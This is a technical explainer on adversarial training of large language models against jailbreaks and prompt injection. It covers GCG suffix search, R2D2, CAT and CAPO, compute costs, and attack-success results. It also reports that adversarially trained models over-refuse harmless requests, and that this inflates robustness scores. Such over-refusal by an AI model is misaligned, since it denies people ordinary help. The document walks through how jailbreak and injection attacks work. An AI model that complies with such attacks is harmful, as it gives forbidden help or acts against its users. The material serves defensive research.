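# Scaling adversarial training to frontier-size language models

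## What adversarial training is and why model size makes it expensive

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to withstand deliberate attempts to make it fail. The developer searches for inputs, or for small changes to the model's internal numbers, that produce bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave correctly in those cases. These two steps alternate until training ends, with each new search run on the updated model. The technique comes from research on image classifiers, and since 2023 researchers have been adapting it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents.

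The search uses the most computing power, because it runs the model many times for each example, and every run of a larger model takes more computation. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang and Birrell, May 2026) still described existing approaches as computationally demanding and hard to scale. Frontier developers use adversarial training anyway. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model whose training took as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs (post-training is the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text). OpenAI then used that model's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

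### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and how to count them

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as working malware. A prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that makes a model act against its user's or developer's instructions. OpenAI gives the example of an email or web page with a planted instruction to upload sensitive data to an outside server. An AI agent going through the inbox reads that instruction along with everything else. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces the weakness to the design of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel. NIST calls this kind of attack "indirect" prompt injection, and uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override an application developer's instructions.

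A model should refuse a jailbreak, but it should ignore a planted instruction and finish the job. If it stops working when it encounters a planted instruction, that is also a failure.

Researchers score both with the attack success rate (ASR). Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a standard set of tests for such attacks, define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

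where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the attack prompts, $f(x_i)$ is the model's reply, $y$ is the harmful behaviour in question, and $c$ is a classifier that returns 1 if the reply shows that behaviour and 0 if not. The formula leaves room for choices that move the number a good deal. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of reply the tester allows could shift the ASR by up to 30% under older scoring methods. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, count only cases that the model handled correctly before the attack, so that plain incompetence does not pass for weakness. OpenAI averages over all attempts. An ASR of 1% per attempt sounds safe, but an attacker who can make a hundred independent attempts would get through about 63% of the time.

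### Where an attack can act

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 or more. A lookup table turns each token into a list of numbers called its token embedding. Each token position then carries a vector, called the residual stream, which every layer of the network takes as input and adds to. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the final value of that vector.

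An attack can change the text itself (a discrete attack) or the vectors the model computes from it (a continuous attack), either at the embeddings or in later layers. Latent adversarial training (LAT) uses continuous attacks at the hidden layers. Discrete attacks take more compute to find, because a token can only be replaced with a different token, and the search has to try replacements to learn which ones work. A vector can be moved slightly in any direction, and a single gradient calculation gives the direction that does the most damage. However, the altered vectors usually don't correspond to any text that someone could type.

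### The min-max objective

Nearly all of this work starts from a formula that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x is an input, $y$ is the correct output for it, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output departs from $y$. The attacker changes the input by $\delta$, which must come from the set of permitted changes $\mathcal{S}$. The inner maximum is the search for the permitted change that raises the loss most. $\mathbb{E}$ averages the resulting loss over examples from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the outer minimum is training, the search for weights that keep this average worst-case loss low. In practice,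 the developer freezes the weights, searches for a $\delta$ that raises the loss, and then takes an ordinary training step with $x+\delta$ in place of $x$.

For images, $\mathcal{S}$ usually limits the change in each pixel to a small amount, epsilon, so that the picture looks the same to a person. The standard search method is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step to raise the loss and pulls the result back inside the limit.

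The formula is attractive because it offers a guarantee that if the loss is small for every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$, no permitted attack works. But the guarantee covers only $\mathcal{S}$, and it holds only if the search comes close to the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues had decent evidence that it does for small image classifiers. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around single images and reached almost the same loss each time. The evidence for text was much weaker, at least at first. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, found that the best text search then available could not both break a model and keep the attack text fluent. Training against a weak search produces a model that resists that search but perhaps few other attacks.

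### What changes when the model writes text

For language models, the set $\mathcal{S}$ includes any string that fits in the model's context, because nobody inspects a prompt to see whether it looks natural and an attacker has no reason to keep the change small. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible strings of 20 tokens. The strings are discrete, so an attacker cannot change one into another gradually. An attack on an image classifier can succeed after a single gradient calculation, whereas Jain and colleagues estimate that attacks on language models take five to six orders of magnitude more compute.

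The attacker's aim changes too. Any wrong label counts as a success against a classifier. Against a chat model the attacker wants a particular harmful answer, $\hat{y}$, and in practice the search often aims only at its opening words, on the theory that a model which has begun to comply will carry on. The inner problem becomes

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; \log P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)$$

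where $P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)$ is the probability that the model gives to the harmful answer after the altered prompt. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, point out that this is a different exercise from raising the loss on the safe answer. It also means that attack and training no longer pull on one and the same quantity, so the tidy guarantee from the image setting does not carry over as it stands. Training has a different job as well. For a classifier, it makes the output steady under small changes to the input. For a chat model, as Mazeika and colleagues put it, training restricts which outputs the model can produce at all.

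### Toward, away and utility

A harmful request has countless harmful answers, and lowering the probability of one of them leaves the rest, a point that *MIXAT* (2025) makes in explaining why the loss needs several parts. Most methods use some version of a loss that Mazeika and colleagues introduced. In the form that *MIXAT* and Xhonneux and colleagues write it, for one harmful and one harmless example, it is

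$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\log P_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}} \;\underbrace{-\,\log P_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

The toward term falls as the safe answer $y$, typically a short refusal, becomes more likely under attack, and the away term falls as the harmful answer $\hat{y}$ becomes less likely. The utility term is the ordinary training loss on a harmless request $x_u$ with a good answer $y_u$, without any attack.

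The form of the away term matters. Mazeika and colleagues wrote it as $-\log(1-P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta))$, which flattens once the harmful answer is improbable. At a probability of 1%, the term is already down to 0.01. The version above has no lower bound. Going from 1% to 0.01% lowers it by another 4.6, so an optimiser will keep lowering it at the expense of everything else. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added a cutoff below which further decreases count for almost nothing. They also tried the flattening version with their continuous attacks and could not find a model that was both robust and useful, so no single form seems right for every attack.

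Without the utility term, the model tends to learn to refuse everything, because the other two terms are computed only on harmful prompts and blanket refusal satisfies both. Jain and colleagues report that a model fine-tuned on harmful prompts alone quickly began refusing harmless requests too. Mixing in harmless data is necessary but not always sufficient. When the same group combined mostly harmless instructions with a training step that pushed the model directly away from harmful answers, it began repeating "cannot" or "harm". Even when harmful prompts made up only 5% of the mix, it still repeated one token over and over.

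Milder damage is easier to miss. Xhonneux and colleagues tested a model that Mazeika's group had trained with all three terms. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the same request began with "Could you please". The harmful training prompts were mostly blunt commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse them. This over-refusal inflates robustness scores because, as OpenAI notes, a model that does less is naturally harder to attack. Another remedy is to penalise the model for drifting from its original answers, which Xhonneux and colleagues did in a variant that needs no harmless data.

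### From image classifiers to chat models

Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it. The first defences used a one-step attack to generate such pictures and added them to the training data. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues replaced the one-step attack with a many-step search, and reached over 89% accuracy under attack on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs. They also found that robust networks need much more capacity than ordinary ones. Researchers working on language models adopted the idea in 2019, perturbing word embeddings, but mainly to improve accuracy. Security became a pressing problem in 2023, when Andy Zou and colleagues published GCG, an automatic search for strings that jailbreak chat models. Jain and colleagues tried adversarial training against it that September. Running the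 search inside the training loop took too much compute, so they trained on attack prompts written by people, and GCG attacks still succeeded 95% or 96% of the time. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, the first method to work against a range of attacks was R2D2, which Mazeika's group published in February 2024. It keeps a pool of GCG strings and updates them as the model changes. Methods that need less compute, because they perturb embeddings or hidden activations instead, followed within months.

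### Counting the cost

The usual unit of cost is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derive a rule of thumb from the structure of the network. In a forward pass, which turns input into output, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ FLOPs per token. The backward pass, which computes gradients, costs about twice as much. Training therefore takes about $6N$ per token, or

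$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 6ND$$

for $D$ tokens, an approximation that later work such as *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) also uses. It leaves out the part of the work that grows with the length of the context. That part is small while the context is much shorter than twelve times the width of the residual stream, and it may not be small for an agent reading long documents.

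Attack search adds passes before each update. Xhonneux and colleagues counted 10 forward and 10 backward passes to make one adversarial example by perturbing embeddings, and 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for R2D2, whose text search is already a shortened one. Applying the rule to those counts, and adding $6N$ for the update itself, gives rough prices for a single example of 1,000 tokens:

| Training step | FLOPs per token | 7 billion parameters | 520 billion parameters |
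|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | $6N$ | $4.2\times10^{13}$ | $3.1\times10^{15}$ |
| Embedding attack | $66N$ | $4.6\times10^{14}$ | $3.4\times10^{16}$ |
| Text attack (R2D2) | about $5{,}200N$ | $3.6\times10^{16}$ | $2.7\times10^{18}$ |

The ratios between the rows are the same at any model size, but the larger model takes 74 times as much compute in every row. Pretraining a model of 520 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens, a pairing that NIST cites as efficient, takes about $3.4\times10^{25}$ FLOPs. Multiplying that by eleven is infeasible, let alone by several hundred, so developers do adversarial training after pretraining, on far less data. With 0.001% of the pretraining compute, a level that Howe and colleagues used in some of their experiments, developers could train on about 110,000 plain examples of 1,000 tokens, 10,000 with an embedding attack, or fewer than 130 with the text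 attack.

Without adversarial training, larger models are not reliably more robust. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within six model families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues, working mostly with classifiers built on language models, found that larger ones were sometimes harder to attack and sometimes not. On a spam-detection task, one family became easier to break after a fiftyfold increase in size. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that attacking larger models takes more compute, but without an equal gain in robustness. With adversarial training, larger models in Howe's experiments needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given robustness, but they still needed more compute in total because each example required so much more.

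### The threat model and the decisions that follow

Developers don't have the resources to defend against every attack, so they must specify which ones to defend against. This specification is called a threat model, and the set $\mathcal{S}$ expresses it mathematically. NIST classifies attackers by their goals, what they control and what they know. An attacker may want to get forbidden help, steal private data, corrupt the system's work or make it unavailable. Some attackers can only send prompts, while others control a web page that the model will read, part of the training data, or the weights themselves. Their knowledge ranges from "white-box", where they have full access to the system, including the weights, to "black-box", where they see little more than the replies.

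Jain and colleagues argue for a further limit, on the attacker's computing budget, to replace image research's limit on visible change. They consider full white-box robustness only an aspiration. Someone with the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, without a clever prompt, so adversarial training mainly protects models available only through a company's interface. In OpenAI's training, each simulated setting has its own threat model, which specifies what the attacker controls (such as part of a file or the body of an email) and what counts as a successful attack.

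Continuous attacks stand in for text attacks during training because they take less compute. Users of a hosted chatbot can't send it altered embeddings, so an epsilon limit on embeddings doesn't describe any real attacker. The developer therefore has to test whether robustness to continuous attacks also brings robustness to text attacks.

The practical decisions then come in roughly this order:

1. Fix the threat model, including what the model should do instead of failing: refuse, or carry on with the task.
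2. Choose the type of attack for the search, whether in text, in embeddings, in hidden activations or by a second model trained to attack.
3. Set the budget, which means dividing compute between longer searches and more examples, and deciding how much over-refusal is tolerable.
4. Run a pilot on smaller models, at several sizes, because a single size cannot reveal a trend.
5. Carry out the full run, with harmless data in the mix and regular checks that the model still answers ordinary requests.
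6. Test the result with attacks that the training did not use, and with harmless requests worded like harmful ones.

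## Training on attacks written as text, and what they cost

People attack chatbots with text, so the most direct defence is to train on text attacks. Producing enough of them is difficult. Most published work generates them with one search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG).

### How GCG finds an attack

Andy Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The attacker appends a suffix of 20 tokens to a harmful request, and the search changes those tokens until the model is likely to open its reply by agreeing. Each step goes as follows:

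1. The model runs forward and backward once. The gradients give a rough estimate of how much each token in the vocabulary would help at each position, and the search shortlists the best 256 tokens for every position.
2. From the 5,120 single-token swaps on these shortlists, the search draws 512 at random. It runs the model forward on each altered suffix to measure how well it works.
3. The search keeps the best suffix and starts again.

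Measuring the effect of token swaps is necessary because gradients predict the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. Trying every possible swap would be more thorough, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it would take a million forward passes per step.

Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps. One attack therefore takes

$$500\times\big(\underbrace{512}_{\text{scoring}}+\underbrace{1}_{\text{forward}}+\underbrace{1}_{\text{backward}}\big)=257{,}000$$

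passes through the model, and 256,000 of them only score candidates. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) singles out this scoring as the part to speed up. Next to it, the price of a backward pass hardly matters. In *Risk Under Pressure*, which scores only 128 candidates per step, counting a backward pass as two, three or four forward passes changes the cost of a step by about 1% for large models.

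*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) puts one GCG step against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at $3.3\times10^{14}$ FLOPs. An attack of 500 steps would therefore take $1.65\times10^{17}$ FLOPs, as much as ordinary training on about 3.4 million tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about nine times as much. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes per attack on a 7-billion-parameter model, using one A100 (a data-centre GPU). That is practical for an attacker, who needs only one string that works. But a developer who wanted a fresh string for each of 4,000 training examples would need over 1,300 GPU-hours, or about eight weeks on one GPU.

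### R2D2: carrying attacks over between updates

Mazeika and colleagues designed R2D2, short for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, to reduce the computation needed to train on GCG attacks. It reuses attacks from one training step to the next, a technique borrowed from research on image classifiers. A single update changes the model only slightly, so a string that nearly worked before should need only a few more search steps.

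R2D2 begins with a pool of 180 attack strings, each paired with the harmful opening it should produce. Every update then has five parts:

1. Draw 8 strings from the pool at random.
2. Run 5 GCG steps on each, against the model as it now stands.
3. On the 8 new strings, compute the toward loss, with a fixed refusal as the safe answer, and the away loss.
4. Compute the utility loss on ordinary conversations from a public dataset, UltraChat.
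5. Add the three losses and update the weights.

After every 50 updates, R2D2 resets a random 20% of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

R2D2 selects each string only once every 22 or 23 updates on average. A string that survives for 250 updates, half of the run, receives about 55 GCG steps in total, compared with 500 in a full attack. R2D2 therefore trains on weaker attacks than a determined attacker would use and relies on the accumulated search being good enough.

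Mazeika and colleagues trained the base version of Mistral 7B this way for 500 updates. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, about a tenth of what 4,000 full attacks would have needed. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of test cases, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, the second most robust model in their comparison. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, the trained model scored 6.0 and Mistral's own chat version scored 6.5.

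The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which a second language model rewrites the request. *MIXAT* tested R2D2 on 40 harmful requests. GCG never succeeded, but persuasive paraphrases worked on 65% of the requests and jailbreaks written by people worked on 45%. Some of the robustness comes from the over-refusal described earlier.

### The published cost ratios

Three papers compare R2D2 with training on continuous attacks and find that R2D2 takes from about 10 to over 700 times as much compute. Xhonneux and colleagues compared it with their two embedding methods, CAT, which mixes in harmless data, and CAPO, which doesn't need any. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, ran R2D2 on Llama 2 7B Chat and compared it with training that attacks both embeddings and hidden activations.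 *MIXAT* estimated the cost of renting GPUs for each method.

| Source | R2D2 compared with | Unit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | CAT or CAPO, one attacked example | Passes | 128.5 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | CAPO, whole run | Passes | 299 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | CAT, whole run | Passes | 708 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | CAT or CAPO, one weight update | Seconds on one A100 | 490 |
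| Sheshadri and colleagues | Embedding and activation attacks, whole run | Passes | 729 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Embedding and activation attacks, whole run | GPU-hours | 36 |
| *MIXAT* | CAT, whole run | Dollars | 9.6 |

The figure of 128.5 is R2D2's 2,570 passes per attack divided by the embedding attack's 20, both given earlier. A full 500-step GCG attack would take 12,850 times as many passes as the embedding attack, so R2D2's shortcut already removes 99% of the search.

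The ratios for whole runs also depend on how many examples each method attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues count 32 attacked examples in each of R2D2's 2,000 updates, or 64,000 in total. CAPO attacks about 23,000 and CAT about 6,200. The ratios of 299 and 708 are therefore partly due to R2D2 attacking more examples, and 128.5 is a better starting point for a developer who plans to attack the same number of examples with either method.

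The two papers also differ on R2D2's training recipe, and neither explains why. Xhonneux and colleagues took the batch size from R2D2's published code, whereas Mazeika and colleagues' paper describes 500 updates with 8 attacked examples each. That makes 4,000 examples, a sixteenth of the total Xhonneux and colleagues counted. With the paper's settings, R2D2 would need about 10 million passes instead of 166 million, and the ratios for the whole run would fall to roughly 19 against CAPO and 44 against CAT.

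### Why passes and GPU-hours diverge

Sheshadri and colleagues report that R2D2 took 6,558 times as much compute as plain refusal training without any attack, while their own method took 9 times as much. By that measure, R2D2 took 729 times as much compute as their method, but it took only about 36 times as many GPU-hours.

One reason is that the count of passes doesn't account for parallelism. The 512 candidates in a GCG step don't depend on one another, so a GPU can score many of them at once. The steps of an embedding attack have to run in sequence, because each begins where the last ended. A pass usually takes much less GPU time in a large batch than in a small one, so R2D2's passes take less GPU time on average.

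The confusion over the recipe may explain as much. Sheshadri and colleagues report that every training run took less than 12 hours, or under 96 GPU-hours for R2D2 on eight GPUs. But Xhonneux and colleagues timed one update of the larger recipe at 1,568 seconds on one A100, so 2,000 updates would take about 870 GPU-hours. Sheshadri and colleagues followed Xhonneux's method of counting, so they may have counted passes for the larger recipe while running something closer to the smaller one. If so, the true ratio in passes would be about 46, not far from 36. The two papers don't give enough detail to settle this.

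The higher cost of backward passes matters less. R2D2's search consists almost entirely of forward passes, and half of an embedding attack's passes are backward. With the rule of thumb given earlier, which Howe and colleagues also use, the ratio for one example becomes

$$\frac{2565\times 2N+5\times 4N}{10\times 2N+10\times 4N}\approx 86$$

instead of 128.5. However, an attack needs gradients only for the input and not for the weights. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) therefore charges only $2N$ for the backward pass of an attack, which brings the ratio back to 128.5. The same paper spreads the cost of R2D2's search over all the training examples, including the harmless ones. In the larger recipe only one example in eight carries an attack, so this makes the search look an eighth as expensive per example, although the total bill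 is the same.

Hardware and software can change the result more than any of these conventions. *MIXAT* bases its price for R2D2 on the 128 GPU-hours that Mazeika and colleagues reported, and its price for CAT on its own run of 13 GPU-hours. Xhonneux and colleagues timed a CAT update at 3.2 seconds, which would put a whole run at about 42 minutes on one GPU, roughly a nineteenth of the GPU time in the *MIXAT* run for the same method on models of the same size.

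The cleanest comparison comes from MIXAT, where the team, code and GPU stayed the same. The method trains on paraphrased requests with embedding attacks on top. In one experiment, GCG strings replaced a tenth of the attacked examples, using 100 search steps instead of 500. On Zephyr-7B, a chat model derived from Mistral 7B, training time on one H200 GPU rose from about 2 hours to 16, and the share of requests on which at least one attack worked fell from 15% to 7.5% (three of 40 requests). Training time also rose about eightfold on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

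Text search used more compute by every measure, but developers can't work out how much a larger model will need by multiplying by a published ratio. They can estimate the FLOPs by counting passes, weighted by length and type. To estimate GPU-hours, they need to time a few updates on the actual hardware.

### Attacks made once and reused

A developer can avoid the repeated search by preparing the attacks before training and reusing them. The cheapest attacks are paraphrases, in which another language model rewrites each harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, such as presenting it as a professional concern. This needs no gradients and no access to the model being trained. *MIXAT* includes several models trained only on such paraphrases, as a baseline for its own method. Generating the paraphrases cost less than a dollar per run. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR)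 on 40 harmful requests for Zephyr-7B and, in the second row, for R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues trained with Zephyr's code.

| Training | Paraphrases | GCG | Jailbreaks written by people | At least one of seven attacks | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 87.5% | 85% | 100% | 100% | none |
| R2D2 | 65% | 0% | 45% | 77.5% | $192 |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 55% | 57.5% | 77.5% | $9 |

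Each kind of training stopped the attack it used but left 77.5% of the requests open to some other attack. An attacker who can try several methods therefore gains as much against R2D2 as against a defence that needs a twentieth of the resources. Training on paraphrases also reduced success rates to 15% or less for three other automated attacks that produce readable text. But more than half of the jailbreaks written by people, which are also readable, still worked. So did 17.5% of the harmful requests sent with no disguise, perhaps because the model had seen so few plain ones in training.

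The baseline did worse on some other models. On Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded about as often after training as before. On Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in the study, jailbreaks written by people still worked on every request, and new paraphrases worked on 35%, even though the model had trained on paraphrase attacks. The Qwen2.5-32B result is hard to attribute to size alone, because the 14-billion-parameter model from the same family resisted nearly all the jailbreaks written by people, and the team reports only one such run per model.

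Paraphrases cover only one style of attack, and they don't change as the model learns. To isolate the second weakness, *MIXAT* tested its full method with every attack, including the embedding attacks, computed in advance on the original model. The share of requests on which at least one attack worked rose from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B, and from 15% to 25% on Zephyr-7B. Once a model has learned to refuse a fixed attack, further training on that attack teaches it little, while a real attacker can search for a new one.

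GCG strings show the same effect. Strings that the team optimised against the original Zephyr-7B worked on 20% of requests to the paraphrase-trained version, but strings optimised against that version worked on 47.5%. Training on a fixed set of prompts, as Jain and colleagues did in 2023, had also failed to protect against GCG.

Some methods refresh their attacks occasionally. Mazeika and colleagues describe one from 2023 that generates new attacks four times during training, and *MIXAT* cites another that computes suffixes in advance and refines only some of them. A separate model trained to write attacks can produce new ones throughout training, without a token-by-token search for each. The experiment with precomputed attacks compared only no refreshing and constant refreshing, so it doesn't show how much robustness a few refreshes would recover.

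## Training against perturbed token embeddings

Attacks on token embeddings don't need to test token swaps, the step that makes GCG slow. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues built two training methods, CAT and CAPO, on these attacks to test whether a model that resists altered embeddings also resists text attacks.

### Projected gradient descent on an embedding

The attacker adds a separate change $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token $i$ in the prompt. The length of each change (the ordinary straight-line length) must not exceed the bound epsilon. Xhonneux and colleagues express epsilon as a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings, so 0.05 means 5% of that length. Each step of the search is

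$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big[\delta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\log P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta$ measures how the log-probability of the harmful answer $\hat{y}$ changes with each coordinate of $\delta$. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ shrinks any $\delta_i$ that has become too long. The method is called "descent" because raising the probability of $\hat{y}$ lowers the loss on it.

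Real embeddings have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the procedure. This example uses the embedding $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, with an epsilon of 0.1, a step size of 0.06, and invented gradients.

1. At the start, $\delta=(0,0)$ and the gradient is $(2,-1)$. The signs are $(+1,-1)$, so $\delta$ becomes $(0.06,-0.06)$. Its length is 0.085, which is within the bound.
2. At the new point the gradient is $(1.5,0.5)$. Both signs are now positive, so $\delta$ becomes $(0.12,0)$. Its length is 0.12, which is too long, so the projection multiplies it by $0.1/0.12$ and gives $(0.1,0)$.

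The attacked embedding, which goes into the training step, is $(0.7,0.8)$.

### CAT

CAT, short for continuous adversarial training, takes over the toward, away and utility terms that Mazeika and colleagues used for R2D2. For one harmful and one harmless example, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,C_{0.5}\big(-\log P_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,C_{-5}\big(\log P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)\big) - \log P_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

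The safe answer $y$ is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The harmful requests come from HarmBench's training set and the harmless ones from UltraChat, with seven harmless examples for every harmful one.

The function $C_c$ is the cut-off:

$$C_c(\ell)=\begin{cases}\ell & \text{if } \ell\ge c\\ 0.999\,c+0.001\,\ell & \text{if } \ell<c\end{cases}$$

In early experiments, the away term tended to dominate training, and models stopped answering harmless requests when it reached extreme values. The toward term caused similar problems. The cut-off does not change a term until it falls to $c$, then reduces its slope to a thousandth of its original value. Lowering the away term from −5 to −9 therefore reduces the total loss by only 0.002, instead of 2. The away term has little effect once the probability of the harmful answer drops below 0.7%, and the toward term has little effect once the probability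 of the refusal passes 61%. For Llama 2, Xhonneux and colleagues set the away term's cut-off to −7.5 instead of −5.

The formula printed in the CAT paper has its two conditions reversed. As printed, the formula would flatten the loss while it is still high and put no lower limit on it. The paper's appendix describes clamping low values, so the printed version is probably a mistake.

Both adversarial terms use the same $\delta$, found by a search that maximizes the likelihood of the harmful answer. A second search could minimize the likelihood of the refusal, but it would roughly double the compute needed for the attack, and Xhonneux and colleagues left this for later work.

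### CAPO

CAPO stands for continuous adversarial preference optimisation. It adapts a family of methods that train a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one not. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). CAPO uses a variant called IPO, which is less prone to overfitting. Its loss for one harmful prompt is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{P_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)}{P_{\theta_0}(\hat{y}\mid x)}$$

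Here $\theta_0$ is the model's weights before training, and a frozen copy with those weights is called the reference model. The quantity $h$ compares how strongly the trained model prefers refusal under attack with how strongly the reference model prefers it without one. With $\beta=0.25$, the setting for Gemma, the target $1/(2\beta)$ is 2. The loss is then zero when the odds of refusal against the harmful answer are $e^2\approx 7.4$ times the reference model's odds. A smaller $\beta$ demands a larger shift. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of the square. It belongs to the DPO version, and minimising the loss with it would drive $h$ ever further from the target.)

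This target lets CAPO train without utility data. In CAT, more refusal keeps lowering the adversarial loss terms until they reach their cut-offs, so training needs harmless examples to counteract the push toward refusal. In CAPO, overshooting the target raises the loss, as does falling short. Xhonneux and colleagues describe this as an implicit penalty on drifting from the original model. But it protects behavior on harmless prompts only indirectly, because the loss covers only harmful ones.

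The reference model gets the clean prompt $x$, without $\delta$. If it got the attacked prompt instead, the more an attack lowered the reference model's log-odds of refusal, the lower the log-odds the trained model would have to reach. Suppose the reference model's log-odds are +4 on the clean prompt and −6 under attack, and the target is an increase of 2 over the reference. Measured from the clean prompt, the trained model must reach +6 under attack. Measured from the attacked prompt, it would only have to reach −4, where the harmful answer is still about 55 times as likely as the refusal.

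Xhonneux and colleagues left the reference model's input clean because training was unstable when they attacked it as well. They suspected that the clean-prompt probabilities were already roughly right. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) derived the same choice in *SecPO*, a defence against prompt injection. They imagine an ideal model that matches the original on clean input and does not change its behaviour when someone plants an instruction. Its output on the attacked input must then equal the original model's output on the clean input, which a developer can compute. They tested the idea with text attacks by changing only the reference input in DPO. The share of test cases in which at least one of up to 800 attack attempts worked fell from 29.2% to 12.3% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 60.9% to 13.3% on Qwen3.6-27B. Average scores on ordinary tasks stayed about the same.

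For jailbreaks, the argument works only if the original model refuses plain harmful requests. Zhang and Birrell found that Zephyr-7B complied with 82.5% of them, so its preferences on clean prompts are a poor standard. When they retrained the model themselves, attacks succeeded an average of 23% of the time after CAPO and 7.5% after CAT. CAPO's higher rate is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

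### Settings and results

Every attack took 10 steps. According to the main text, epsilon was 0.1 for Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), 0.075 for Zephyr-7B, and 0.05 for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. The paper's list of settings instead gives 0.3 for CAT on Gemma and Phi-3, and 0.05 for CAPO on Phi-3.

To save memory, Xhonneux and colleagues froze the original weights and stored them at 4 bits each, so a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 3.5 gigabytes instead of 14 at the usual 16 bits. They trained only low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights added to every linear layer. They also cut training examples to 256 tokens for CAT and 128 for CAPO, far shorter than the documents an AI agent might read.

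The table shows the share of 40 HarmBench test behaviours on which each attack succeeded. Besides GCG, the attacks were AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR, which uses a second language model to repeatedly rewrite the request in response to the target's replies. MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
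| Gemma 2B | None | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 5.8 |
| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 4.6 |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 4.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 8.1 |
| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 7.4 |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.5 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 6.7 |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 5.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | None | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 7.3 |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 5.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 6.3 |
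| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 |

(The paper's own table labels the trained Zephyr as CAPO, but the text discusses it as CAT and the settings list it only there.)

GCG became much less effective against every model, although no model had trained on a GCG string. PAIR, however, worked as often as before on Phi-3 with CAT and nearly as often on Mistral. On Mistral, prompts filled with 64 examples of compliance worked on every behaviour before CAT and on none after it.

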